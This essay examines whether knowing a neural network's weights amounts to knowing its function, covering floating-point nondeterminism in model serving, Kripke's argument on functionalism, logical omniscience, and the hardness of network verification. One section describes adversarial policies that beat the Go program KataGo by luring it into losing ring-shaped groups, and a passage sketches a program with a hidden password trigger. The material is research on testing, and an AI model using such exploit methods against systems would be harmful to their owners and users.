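At the point where one pair of runs diverged, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in the first run, but "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in the second. Small rounding errors can therefore build up enough to erase a lead of almost six percentage points.

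In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, on the same chip, changing nothing else. Repeated runs in the same format agreed exactly. Switching formats changed the text for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the test.

They also state exactly when the chosen token changes. Let z(v) be the score of token v in one format, Δz(v) the change in that score on switching to the other format, and a the leading token. If neither format produces a tie for first place, the leader changes if and only if some other token b satisfies

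Δz(b) − Δz(a) > z(a) − z(b)

The top-scoring token changes only if another token's score rises relative to it by more than the gap between the top two scores, so most changes happen where that gap is tiny. Of 100 mathematics prompts given to the small model TinyLlama, 59 led to different texts, and in 30 of those the top two scores were exactly equal in BF16 where the texts first differed.

Average scores can hide such changes. When a different model answered 100 mathematics problems, it got 9 right only in BF16 and 10 right only in FP16, so its total was 27 in BF16 and 28 in FP16.

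### What counts as the input and what counts as the output

A service that gives 80 different answers to one prompt at temperature 0 is not computing a function of the prompt, because a function gives only one output for each input. The server as a whole can still be deterministic, because the same complete set of requests, processed in the same way, always produces the same outputs. Thinking Machines Lab observes that, for any one user, the other users are an unpredictable property of the system rather than an input.

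Xin and colleagues write out everything the output depends on:

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

A served model's output can depend on the prompt, the seed that starts the random-number generator, the model's code and weights, the deployment (including the serving software and the type and number of GPUs), the fixed settings for choosing kernels, and the state of the batch (including the other requests and the contents of the cache). The output is a function of all these inputs together. It is a function of the inputs without the batch state only if engineers have arranged for every batch state to give the same output.

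For some models, more digits would not remove the dependence on B. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) points out that when each expert can take only a limited number of tokens, other people's text in the same batch can affect which experts a token goes to. Even the idealised function must then include the batch as an input.

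Text may also not be the right output to consider. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that language models implement probability distributions over texts, not fixed functions, and that insisting on one answer per prompt hides rare failures and alternative lines of reasoning. That is a good reason to sample many answers when testing a model, but the network still computes a function whose outputs are distributions, because in exact arithmetic it assigns one fixed distribution to each input, as they themselves say. Counting the seed as an input gives a function whose outputs are texts.

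How much has to be specified depends on which output one has in mind:

| What to specify | Logits in exact arithmetic | Logits on a real machine | Text from a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum input length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number format, hardware and order of addition | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rest of the batch and state of the cache | Only if other requests affect which experts a token goes to | Yes, unless the software makes them irrelevant | Yes, unless the software makes them irrelevant |
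| Tokeniser and any text the service adds to the prompt | No | No | Yes |
| Sampling rule, seed and maximum output length | No | No | Yes |

The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, matters only in the last column because the network itself takes tokens as input, while people type text. The maximum output length matters because a model may not stop by itself, and an answer cut off at the limit is a different output from the complete answer. Du and colleagues cut answers off after 256 tokens, while Yuan and colleagues allowed their reasoning models 32,768.

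Whether two machines agree also depends on what is compared. Their logits may differ in the last digit even when they choose all the same tokens. Even different tokens may not affect the result of the task. Du and colleagues compared programs that a model wrote when run in BF16 and in FP16. The full texts matched on 26.2% of problems, but the two programs both passed or both failed on 97.6%.

### Who is in a position to specify it

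Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) can choose everything in the table. The published weights and architecture define the idealised function exactly. The machine function is harder to specify, even for someone who owns the machine.

Part of the difficulty is that the matrix multipliers in AI chips do not follow IEEE 754, the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic, and differ between vendors (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025, *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*). To find out how four NVIDIA chips round, Khattak and Mikaitis designed inputs whose outputs would reveal details such as how many digits the chip keeps while adding. They then compared their software models with the real chips on ten million random inputs, and corrected the models until every bit agreed. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) describes similar work on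 three generations of AMD chips, and notes that the arithmetic can differ even between chips from one vendor. People outside these companies can therefore have every weight of a network and still have to learn by experiment how its most basic operations work. Agreement on ten million inputs is strong evidence that a model is correct, but not proof, because the chips accept vastly more inputs.

Serving software raises a similar problem, although much of its source code is public. Xin and colleagues tested which kernels agree bit for bit. For one model, 18 configurations of a kernel all agreed with the one that SGLang's deterministic mode uses. In another case, two settings of an attention kernel disagreed on 31 of 32 values. Xin and colleagues had to run the kernels to find this out, because nothing in the source code distinguished the two cases.

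Two companies that offer the same open-weight model may therefore offer different machine functions. *DiFR* notes that real deployments use varied software, custom kernels and several types of GPU. Du and colleagues explain that the published file does not determine the number format either, because serving software converts the weights to BF16 or FP16 according to its defaults or the operator's settings.

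People who use a model only through a service have black-box access. They know their inputs and the model's outputs, but usually not the weights, the hardware or the batch. The provider may also replace the model without changing its name. Joshi and colleagues report that OpenAI lets users set a seed and returns a "system fingerprint" that helps them notice changes, but promises only "mostly consistent" results. The provider has the weights and can look up its own hardware. But Qin and colleagues point out that unless its server is deterministic, the provider cannot reliably reproduce even a single request's output without recreating the load and cache history under which the request first ran.

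### Whether the machine itself settles the function

A full specification defines what a machine is supposed to do, but every physical machine has limited memory and eventually breaks. The philosopher Saul Kripke therefore argued that a physical machine alone does not determine which function it computes. He used this argument against functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by their roles, much as a program's states are. Kripke published the argument only as a long footnote in 1982 and developed it in lectures in 1984. In *Kripke on Functionalism*, Burgess (2016) reconstructs it from a transcript.

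A calculator that everyone says multiplies has finite memory, so it cannot give the product of every pair of numbers. "Nultiplication" is the function that gives the product for numbers below N and 0 otherwise, where N is larger than the number of particles in the visible universe. Every answer the calculator will ever give fits both multiplication and nultiplication. We cannot rule out nultiplication by saying that the calculator would go on multiplying beyond N if it never ran out of memory or malfunctioned. A machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and stopping may be a malfunction under one program but correct under another. Saying this therefore already assumes which program the machine is supposed to run.

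The designers' intentions determine which program a manufactured calculator runs. Kripke accepted this answer for artefacts, but denied that it helps with an object that fell from the sky or with a brain, which no human designed.

Stabler (1987) argued in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* that a system computes a function if physical laws guarantee the right outputs whenever the system operates normally for long enough. This account does not depend on a designer. Stabler's example is a wire that passes on however many voltage pulses it receives, and so computes the identity function on whole numbers.

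Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, replies with the example of a wire that carries up to ten pulses and emits nothing if it receives more. The wire can be described as a limited device for identity or as a perfect device for "quidentity", which matches identity up to ten and returns 0 for larger numbers. Normal operation would mean passing on eleven pulses under the first description and blocking them under the second, so the condition presupposes the function it was meant to identify. The example shows how hard it is to define "normal" without mentioning the function, although Stabler held that a small addition to the standard account avoids this circularity.

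Rounding is an easier case than multiplication because the two candidate functions differ on an input that anyone can try in a second. A chip that returns 0 for (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 has made a mistake if it is meant to add real numbers, which would give 0.1, but not if it is meant to add double-precision numbers.

We can answer that question by appealing to design if we say whose design we mean. The chip's designers intended it to round, so 0 is correct by their specification. Someone who wrote the network's equations with real numbers in mind would call 0 wrong. Design is less help with batch size. Nobody intended the wording of Feynman's birthplace to depend on how busy a server was, and a programmer who asks for a matrix product normally accepts any order of addition. In the example with two cores, totals of 12.3 and 12.5 fit this intention equally well.

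Idealising the chip leaves a similar choice about which limits to remove. With unlimited memory and lifespan but the same double-precision numbers, the chip still gives 0. If it also has unlimited digits, it gives 0.1. One could argue for unlimited digits because results stabilise as precision increases, as they did when Yuan and colleagues moved from BF16 to FP32. But a chip with more digits is a different chip, just as a wire that carries twenty pulses is a different wire.

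Dewhurst (2020) argues in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* that there are only hardware problems and programming errors, with no separate category of computational malfunction. On this view, the 0 is not a hardware problem, because the chip did what its makers specified. It is a programming error only if the programmer needed 0.1.

The function we attribute to a trained network also depends on which of its builders' intentions we appeal to. The builders of an animal classifier intended it to name animals correctly. If that intention determined the function, the network would compute its target function by definition, and every wrong label would be a malfunction. But the builders also specified the arithmetic, and a network that labels a wolf "dog" may have carried out that arithmetic perfectly.

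## Whether having the algorithm amounts to knowing the function

Once an engineer has fixed the weights, the number format, the order of addition and everything else the output depends on, only one function fits. It is tempting to conclude that the engineer now knows that function. The argument is short:

1. We know the network's weights and operations.
2. The weights and operations determine the output for every input.
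3. So we know the function the network computes.

Both premises can be true, but the conclusion follows only if people who know something also know everything it determines, and they often don't. For example, millions of people know the rules of chess, which determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but nobody knows whether White can.

### Logical omniscience

A closure principle extends knowledge from premises to their consequences. On a modest version, someone who knows P and knows that P implies Q is in a position to know Q. This lets the engineer conclude from the weights that exactly one function fits them. But the engineer can't use it to conclude that no input makes the network print the password, because the engineer knows only that the weights imply either that statement or its negation, and not which one. Step 3 needs a far stronger principle, on which anyone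 who knows P knows everything P implies, including implications nobody has noticed.

A person whose knowledge met the stronger principle would be logically omniscient. Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that most formal accounts of knowledge treat people as if they were. In the best-known account, which goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, a person knows a statement if it is true in every possible world that fits the person's information. If P is true in all those worlds, anything P implies is too, so the person also knows whatever P implies. Truths of arithmetic hold in every possible world, so on this account everyone already knows them all. Hintikka called this the problem of logical omniscience. Aaronson describes it as the problem of giving an account of knowledge on which people can learn new things "without leaving their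 armchairs".

An example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, which Aaronson repeats, shows that people can know a fact well enough to answer one question but not another. Many people can confirm in a few seconds that 43 × 37 is 1,591, since the product is 40² − 3². Most of them would take much longer to find the prime factors of 1,591, although the same fact answers both questions. Similarly, a single input-output pair can answer both "what output does this input give?" and "which input gives this output?", but running the network answers only the first question.

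Aaronson objects that if we give up on closure and treat a person's knowledge as a list of truths with gaps, the list would not explain how anyone comes to know anything. He suggests starting instead from knowing how. On this view, knowing Spanish means having a method for handling a huge range of sentences in a reasonable time, and knowing a fact may often mean having a method that covers it. This suggestion also provides the best defence of step 3.

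### Knowing a function by being able to evaluate it

On this defence, knowing a function means being able to produce its value for any input. A child who has learned long multiplication hasn't gone through every product but can multiply any two numbers, and that is enough for us to say the child knows how to multiply. The owner of a network can likewise get its output for any input, usually within seconds.

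A defender of the view that having the algorithm amounts to knowing the function can add that we don't normally expect people who know a function to be able to answer questions about all of its values at once. In 1900, anyone who could multiply could evaluate xⁿ + yⁿ − zⁿ, but nobody knew whether it was ever 0 when x, y and z are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number above 2. Andrew Wiles settled that question in the 1990s by proving Fermat's Last Theorem. It would be strange to say that nobody before Wiles knew which function xⁿ + yⁿ − zⁿ was.

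All of this seems right, but it defends step 3 by weakening it. Mathematicians in 1900 could evaluate the expression, but they would have been wrong to infer that they knew whether it was ever 0. "Knowing a function" can mean at least three things: identifying the function, evaluating it, and answering global questions about it.

A person can pick out a function with any description that fits only that function. Someone who has never seen the model's weights may be able to do it with "the function computed by the newest model on that server."

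We can have some of the three achievements without the others. Let h(n) be 1 for every whole number n if P = NP, and 0 for every n otherwise. (P = NP is the unsettled claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.) This definition picks out exactly one function, and we know a global fact about it, that it is constant. Yet nobody knows for certain what h(1) is, although most computer scientists expect it to be 0. By contrast, the Fermat expression was easy to evaluate at any point, but the global question about it stayed open for some 350 years.

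Someone who has a network's operations can answer some questions about the whole function immediately. For example, they can see that a network ending in ReLU never gives a negative output. So they may know a good deal about the function, but how much they know depends on the question.

If knowing a function means being able to evaluate it, the first premise is also unnecessary. A customer with black-box access can obtain the output for any input too, at least while the service is running and behaves consistently, so by this standard the customer knows the function as well as the company that holds the weights does. If knowing the function instead required evaluating it without a machine, nobody would know it. A person doing one multiplication per second would need more than 3,000 years to work through a forward pass with 100 billion weights for a single token.

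### A program with no hidden steps

SHA-256 is a hash function, which scrambles a message into a short string of fixed length. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes its every step. For a 256-bit input, the program first pads the message to 512 bits by adding a 1, then 191 zeros, then the message's length written in 64 bits. It cuts the result into sixteen 32-bit words and expands these to 64 words. Eight more words, which start at fixed published values, then go through 64 rounds of mixing, each using one of the 64 words. The mixing rotates bits, combines them with logical operations, and adds numbers, dropping any carry past the 32nd bit. Finally, the program adds the eight starting values back in, and the resulting eight words form the 256-bit hash.

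Suppose a program returns 1 if the SHA-256 hash of its 256-bit input equals a given string, say 256 zeros, and 0 otherwise. On bits, the small network f computes exclusive-or, relu(x1 + x2 − 1) computes "and", and 1 − x computes "not". SHA-256 can be broken down into on the order of 100,000 of these operations, so chaining the pieces together turns the program into a ReLU network whose weights are all known. Every value in the network is a small whole number, so rounding and the order of addition don't change its output on this domain.

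Nobody can say whether this function is constantly 0. Suppose the hash behaves like a function chosen at random. Each of the 2^256 inputs then has one chance in 2^256 of producing the given string, and the chance that all of them miss is

(1 − 1/2^256)^(2^256) ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

That leaves a chance of about 63% that at least one input gives 1. The program is deterministic, so the 63% reflects our uncertainty about the function it computes. It also rests on an assumption about SHA-256 that nobody has proved.

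Running the program hardly helps. Even the imaginary machine from earlier would try only about 3 × 10^35 of the roughly 10^77 inputs. If none of those gave 1, the probability of 0.63 would fall by about 10^−42. Someone who predicted 0 every time would almost certainly never be wrong in practice, but still wouldn't know whether the function is constant.

A single exception among 10^77 inputs wouldn't matter if inputs arrived at random. But suppose the programmer chose the string by hashing a secret 256-bit password. The programmer would know that the function is not constant and could make the program return 1 at any time, while everyone else could read the same program line by line without finding this out. They all know the same operations, so the programmer's extra knowledge must come from somewhere else.

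If someone found a fast way to work backwards from a hash, they might find an input that gives 1 and settle the question. We would then know something new about the function, although the steps of the program have been public for more than twenty years. In December 2026 US agencies said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The next day, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

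### The largest known prime and the next one

Aaronson raises a similar puzzle about numbers. The largest known prime in the July 2026 update of PrimePages' *The Largest Known Primes* (1994) is 2^136,279,841 − 1, which has 41,024,320 digits. Luke Durant found it in October 2024 (GIMPS 2024). The phrase "the first prime larger than 2^136,279,841 − 1" picks out exactly one number, which is certainly prime. A program that tries each larger number in turn is bound to find it, because Chebyshev proved that there is always a prime between N and 2N. But writing down the phrase or the program would not break the record, so having them is not enough for knowing the prime.

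The last digit is easy to work out from the description of the record prime, 2^136,279,841 − 1, but not from the description of the next prime. Powers of 2 end in 2, 4, 8 and 6 in rotation, and the exponent leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the power ends in 2 and the record prime ends in 1. The next prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and nobody knows which.

Aaronson's criterion is efficient computation. We know an algorithm that takes k and writes out the digits of 2^k − 1 in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits. We know no algorithm that provably outputs the first prime after 2^k − 1 in polynomial time. Testing a single candidate takes polynomial time, so the obstacle is the number of candidates that might need testing.

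A proof of Cramér's conjecture would remove the obstacle, because the conjecture limits the gap between neighbouring n-digit primes to about n². Aaronson notes that "the first prime larger than 2^k − 1" would then describe a known prime by his criterion. When he wrote, the best bound anyone could derive, even assuming the Riemann hypothesis, was about n·2^(n/2) for primes of n binary digits. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed, was an open problem until November 2026. Its proof makes that bound certain but no smaller, and for the record prime the bound has about 20 million digits.

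The next prime is probably much closer than that, since gaps between primes of this size average about 94 million. But the candidates are not of the form 2^k − 1, so the special test for numbers of that form can't be used on them. Scientific American's *Record-Breaking Prime Number, 41 Million Digits Long, Blows Mathematicians’ Mind* describes this test as much faster than any general method.

The criterion gives a strange result when applied to the complete table of a network's inputs and outputs. The table for the hash program would count as known, although nobody can say whether it contains a 1. The table has 2^256 rows, and a computer can write each row in about the same number of steps, so the total number of steps is proportional to the table's length. That counts as efficient when we measure steps against the size of the output. Nobody could print the table, but Aaronson also allows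 known primes that are too long to print.

It makes more sense to apply the criterion to the answer we want. Let b be the largest output in the hash program's table. We know that b is 0 or 1, and we can write a one-line program that prints 0 and another that prints 1, but nobody can prove which of them prints b. So by Aaronson's criterion b is unknown, just as the next prime is, even though b is only one digit long. The output for a given input is known by the same criterion, because the forward pass computes it efficiently.

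Aaronson takes a related approach to logical omniscience by asking which families of questions a person can answer quickly. One difficulty he acknowledges is that a question belongs to many families. Most people find "Is 432,150 composite?" hard if they treat it as a case of "is this large number composite?", but easy if they treat it as a case of "is this large number ending in 0 composite?". Similarly, "is the output ever negative?" is trivial for networks that end in ReLU but may be hard for others.

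Another difficulty is that growth rates strictly apply only to families of problems with no largest member. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take about 10^60 steps, but a fixed number counts as polynomial however large it is. A trained network also has a fixed size, so the same caution applies to proofs that questions about networks are hard in general. Aaronson replies that growth rates have usually been a good guide to difficulty at realistic sizes. That is a fair presumption, but it can be wrong for a particular network.

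Kripke proposed a different test in lectures in 1992. Mark Steiner reports it in *Kripke on Logicism, Wittgenstein, and De Re Beliefs about Numbers* (2011), and Stewart Shapiro discusses it in *Computing with Numbers and Other Non-Syntactic Things* (2017). Some descriptions of a number leave open which number it is. A guest who hears that there are as many people in the room as primes below 100 can still ask how many that is. Anyone who grew up with decimal numerals has no need to ask this after hearing "25", and Kripke called such a term a "buck-stopper".

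Kripke's test is about the form in which a person has the number, whereas Aaronson's is about how much computation it takes to find it. "The number of primes below 100" is easy to work out but is not a buck-stopper. One can object that Kripke's test depends too much on upbringing, since a person raised on binary would want to hear "11001" rather than "25".

A function has no obvious buck-stopper, or description that leaves no question about its identity, but a file of weights is a poor candidate. Two files of weights can differ everywhere and still define the same function, for example when someone reorders or rescales the hidden units, whereas two decimal numerals in standard form name the same number only if their digits match. For the small network f, the three-case rule (0, then s, then 2 − s) comes close to settling which function it is, but nobody has anything similar for a language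 model.

### Surveyability

The numeral "25" settles the question partly because it is short enough to take in. Wittgenstein similarly held, in his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that people can reproduce it easily and be sure that the copy is the same proof. Suppose someone proves that 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 by writing out long rows of strokes. A reader checking the proof would have to count the strokes, and would rely on ordinary numerals to do it. Wittgenstein concluded that the short notation is what convinces the reader, and that the strokes alone could not. A complete printout of a forward pass would have the same problem, because anyone checking its 100 billion multiplications would use another computer.

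The four-colour theorem made this a practical question in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Part of the proof involved checking well over a thousand configurations, which took a computer about 1,200 hours. Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that no mathematician had surveyed this proof or ever could. Mathematicians accepted the theorem because they trusted the computer, and he thought this introduced a kind of experiment into mathematics.

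Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that mathematicians have equally empirical grounds for trusting their own pencil calculations. Paul Teller argued the same year that surveying is how we check that something is a proof, and is not part of what makes it one. On his view, a computer is a new way of checking, like pencil and paper. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-color theorem's proof that a general-purpose proof checker could verify, so mathematicians no longer had to trust a program written specially for the theorem.

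The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a more extreme case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with the AI model Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, without a readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code matches the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared their "full confidence" in it. Alpöge first put the written version at more than 250,000 pages, then said that this was a joke and the true length was 60,000.

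Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true without having surveyed the proof, though as Torres points out, the checks don't explain it. People could likewise know a single global fact about a network without taking in everything that establishes it. But the Lean code ends in a short theorem about infinitely many cases, and a network's weights come with no such theorem.

"Surveyable" may also be too vague to be useful. In *Wang's Paradox* (1975), Michael Dummett raised a version of this objection against strict finitists, who accept only the numbers and proofs that people could actually construct. A one-line proof is surveyable. If a proof of n lines is surveyable, then surely a proof of n + 1 lines is too. It follows that every proof is surveyable, however long, which is absurd. Dummett concluded that mathematics cannot rest on such notions, though Crispin Wright later defended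 strict finitism in *Strict Finitism* (1982).

The same reasoning would show that everyone is short, yet we can tell short people from tall ones. Vagueness is a serious problem for founding arithmetic on surveyability, but much less of one here, because a table with four rows is clearly surveyable and one with 10^5000 rows is clearly not. The Riemann proof might be a borderline case for a team of readers, since reading its 17 million lines at one per second would take 197 days without a break.

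### KataGo

The designers of SHA-256 meant it to be hard to work backwards from an output, but nobody designed KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, with that purpose. Its code and weights are public, and it plays far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses both to look ahead. The number of "visits" is a measure of how much it searches for each move.

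*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo by having it play KataGo repeatedly. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not work directly from its weights. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The paper also reports that the attack could still succeed when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

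The attacking program is not good at Go in general. It gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then gradually surrounds it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned to use this strategy without a computer's help and convincingly beat a range of superhuman Go programs. The weakness therefore covers a large family of positions that a person can reach on purpose.

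Anyone with the public files could have checked KataGo's reply in any one of these positions, but finding the positions took a search. The search used KataGo's replies in a great many individual positions to establish that some ways of playing reliably beat it. Claiming that no such way exists is a different kind of claim, and KataGo's developers encountered the difference when they tried to repair the program. From December 2022, they added positions from the attack to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes what happened when researchers retrained the attacker against the repaired networks.

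| KataGo network | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on the original attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on later attacks as well | 65,536 | 56% |

The retrained attackers used new versions of the ring, including a larger, oblong one, all of which a human player could easily have handled. Their win rates were lower than the original attacker's, which suggests that the extra training made attacks harder to find, though it did not eliminate them. Before each new attacker appeared, someone who tested the repaired network only against the old one could have believed the problem was solved.

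The May 2024 network is the most recent one in those tests. KataGo has remained stronger than the best humans in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a match against it despite a two-stone head start. He won the second game by 4.5 points with the same head start, which was worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also won the third, taking the match 2–1 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*).

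A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing senseless moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His claim is consistent with the earlier results, but only games against a current KataGo network, at a stated number of visits, would show whether the weakness is still there.

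## How hard it is to derive facts about all inputs from the weights

The weights of the Go program KataGo already determined that a ring of stones could beat it, but researchers found this weakness by playing against the program, not by reading the weights. Perhaps nobody had yet learned how to read such facts from the weights. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, also gives reasons to think that no fast method of doing so works for every network.

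### Rice's theorem

The best-known limit on deriving a program's behaviour from its text is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It applies to programs for Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory, and it concerns extensional properties, which depend only on the function a program computes. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.

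The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether any given program ever outputs 1. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P, ignores its result and then outputs 1. The new program outputs 1 exactly if P stops, so the algorithm would also decide whether P stops, which is impossible. Similar constructions work for the other properties.

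Rice's theorem does not apply here, because it relies on programs that might run forever, and a forward pass always ends after a fixed number of steps. If the set of possible inputs is finite, as it is for a language model with a maximum input length, running the network on every input would answer any question about the function.

A ReLU network on real numbers has infinitely many possible inputs, but many questions about all of them can be settled in a finite number of steps. Each ReLU unit either passes its sum on or gives zero, so 300 units have at most 2^300 on-off patterns. Within one pattern, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Checking whether the output exceeds 1 anywhere in that pattern's region is a linear-programming problem, which fast algorithms can solve. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that for a network without ReLU units,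 such questions reduce directly to linear programming.

There are 2^300 patterns to check, or about 2 × 10^90, far more than the 3 × 10^35 forward passes of the imaginary machine from earlier. But many patterns never occur, and a clever algorithm may skip most of the others, so the large number alone doesn't prove that the question is hard. The evidence that it is hard comes from logic.

### A formula turned into a network

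The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some choice of true (1) or false (0) for each variable in a formula makes the formula true. The formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins literals with "or". A literal is a variable x or its negation, whose value is 1 − x. Many practical problems take this form, such as finding a timetable that obeys a list of rules.

A ReLU network can evaluate any such formula. Let s be the sum of a clause's literals, which is 0 if they are all false and at least 1 otherwise. The value of the clause is then

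c = 1 − relu(1 − s)

and the value of a formula with m clauses is

relu(c1 + c2 + … + cm − (m − 1))

If every clause is true, the sum is m and the output is 1. If at least one is false, the sum is at most m − 1 and the output is 0.

Take the formula "(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or not x2)". Its clauses have the sums x1 + x2 and 2 − x1 − x2, which gives the network

h(x1, x2) = relu(1 − relu(1 − x1 − x2) − relu(x1 + x2 − 1))

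On the four pairs of bits its outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so h is yet another network for exclusive-or.

A formula with 300 variables and 1,200 three-literal clauses becomes a network with 1,201 ReLU units. Its forward pass takes fewer than 5,000 multiplications, which a phone can do in an instant. But there are again 2^300 possible inputs, and no known method is guaranteed to find out quickly whether any of them makes the network output 1.

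NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution quickly. One such problem is whether any input of bits makes a given network output 1, because one can check a proposed input by running the network on it. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that every problem in NP can be translated into satisfiability. Satisfiability can in turn be translated into the question about networks, so a fast algorithm for that question would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Problems in NP with this property, including the question about networks, are called NP-complete.

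No polynomial-time algorithm for this exists unless P = NP, which was still an open question in early December 2026.

Deciding the opposite claim, that no input gives 1, is coNP-complete. A single input that gives 1 refutes the claim, but no known type of short, easily checked proof establishes it whenever it is true.

The problem is hard even though the weights are easy to understand. Anyone can read the formula off the first layer, and when the inputs are bits, each hidden unit gives 1 exactly when its clause is false. Unlike the hash program, the network has no step designed to be hard to undo. Even a complete and correct account of how a network works can therefore leave a question about all its inputs unanswered.

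The domain matters here too. If the inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, setting all of them to 0.5 gives every three-literal clause a sum of 1.5, so the network outputs 1 whether or not the formula is satisfiable. Adding a second output that sums x − relu(2x − 1) over all the inputs restores the original question. This expression is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, so the second output is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. Deciding whether any input gives 1 on the first output and 0 on the second is again NP-complete. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) credits a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues, which introduced the verifier Reluplex, with establishing that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete.

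### Whether two networks compute the same function

Checking whether two networks compute the same function can be as hard as deciding whether a Boolean formula is satisfiable. Any such formula can be turned into a network that outputs 1 when its input bits satisfy the formula and 0 when they don't. That network computes the same function on bits as a network that always outputs 0 exactly if the formula is unsatisfiable, so a fast way to check whether two networks agree on all bit inputs would also be a fast way to decide satisfiability.

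In small cases, one can do the comparison by hand. Let s = x1 + x2. The network h outputs 0 if s is below 0, s if it is between 0 and 1, 2 − s if it is between 1 and 2, and 0 if it is above 2. Jurafsky and Martin's version of the exclusive-or network, with ReLU on the output unit, computes the same function for all real inputs, although its weights are different.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that deciding whether two networks compute the same function on all real inputs takes polynomial time if each has one hidden layer and no ReLU on its output. The problem is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers greater than one.

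Two networks compute the same function if the difference between their outputs is 0 for every input. If each network has one hidden layer, this difference can bend only along the flat boundaries where a unit switches on or off. Bends along different boundaries can't cancel, so an algorithm can check each boundary separately. If the bends cancel along every boundary, the difference is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and for n inputs, testing n + 1 suitably chosen points is enough to tell whether it is always 0. This method fails with a second hidden layer, which can bend the function along boundaries that are themselves bent.

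Engineers who speed up a language model avoid the general problem of checking whether two unrelated networks compute the same function. Key-value caching and FlashAttention rely on algebra that holds for any weights.

### Narrow networks, repeated runs and transformers

Facts about all inputs can be hard to derive even when the network's shape is tightly restricted. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network ever outputs 0 is NP-complete, even if the network has a single input between 0 and 1 and only four units per layer.

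Such a narrow network can still be complicated because it can be deep. The function

t(x) = relu(2x) − relu(4x − 2)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as x goes to 1. Feeding its output into a second copy gives two peaks, and a third copy gives four. A chain of 40 copies uses 80 ReLU units and produces a zigzag with 2^40 straight pieces, about 1.1 trillion. The small network f needed only three cases, but the same kind of description for this chain would be far too long to write out. The zigzag itself is very orderly, though, and "fold the interval in half 40 times" describes it completely. The hard cases are those in which nobody knows a short description that answers the question.

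The problem remains hard even when less precision is required. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* also proves that telling networks whose lowest output is 0 from networks whose output stays well above 0 is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP.

The questions get harder still if a network runs repeatedly on its own output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies the problem of finding the worst output that networks with four units per layer can reach within T runs, to within an error of less than 1/4. This is NP-hard if the size of the problem grows in proportion to T. If T is written in binary, a short description can specify an enormous number of runs, and the problem becomes NEXP-hard. Some problems in NEXP are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either, even if P = NP. With no limit on T, no algorithm can solve the problem, much as in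 Rice's theorem.

A language model also takes its own output as input, but its number format is fixed and its text has a maximum length, so questions about it remain answerable in principle.

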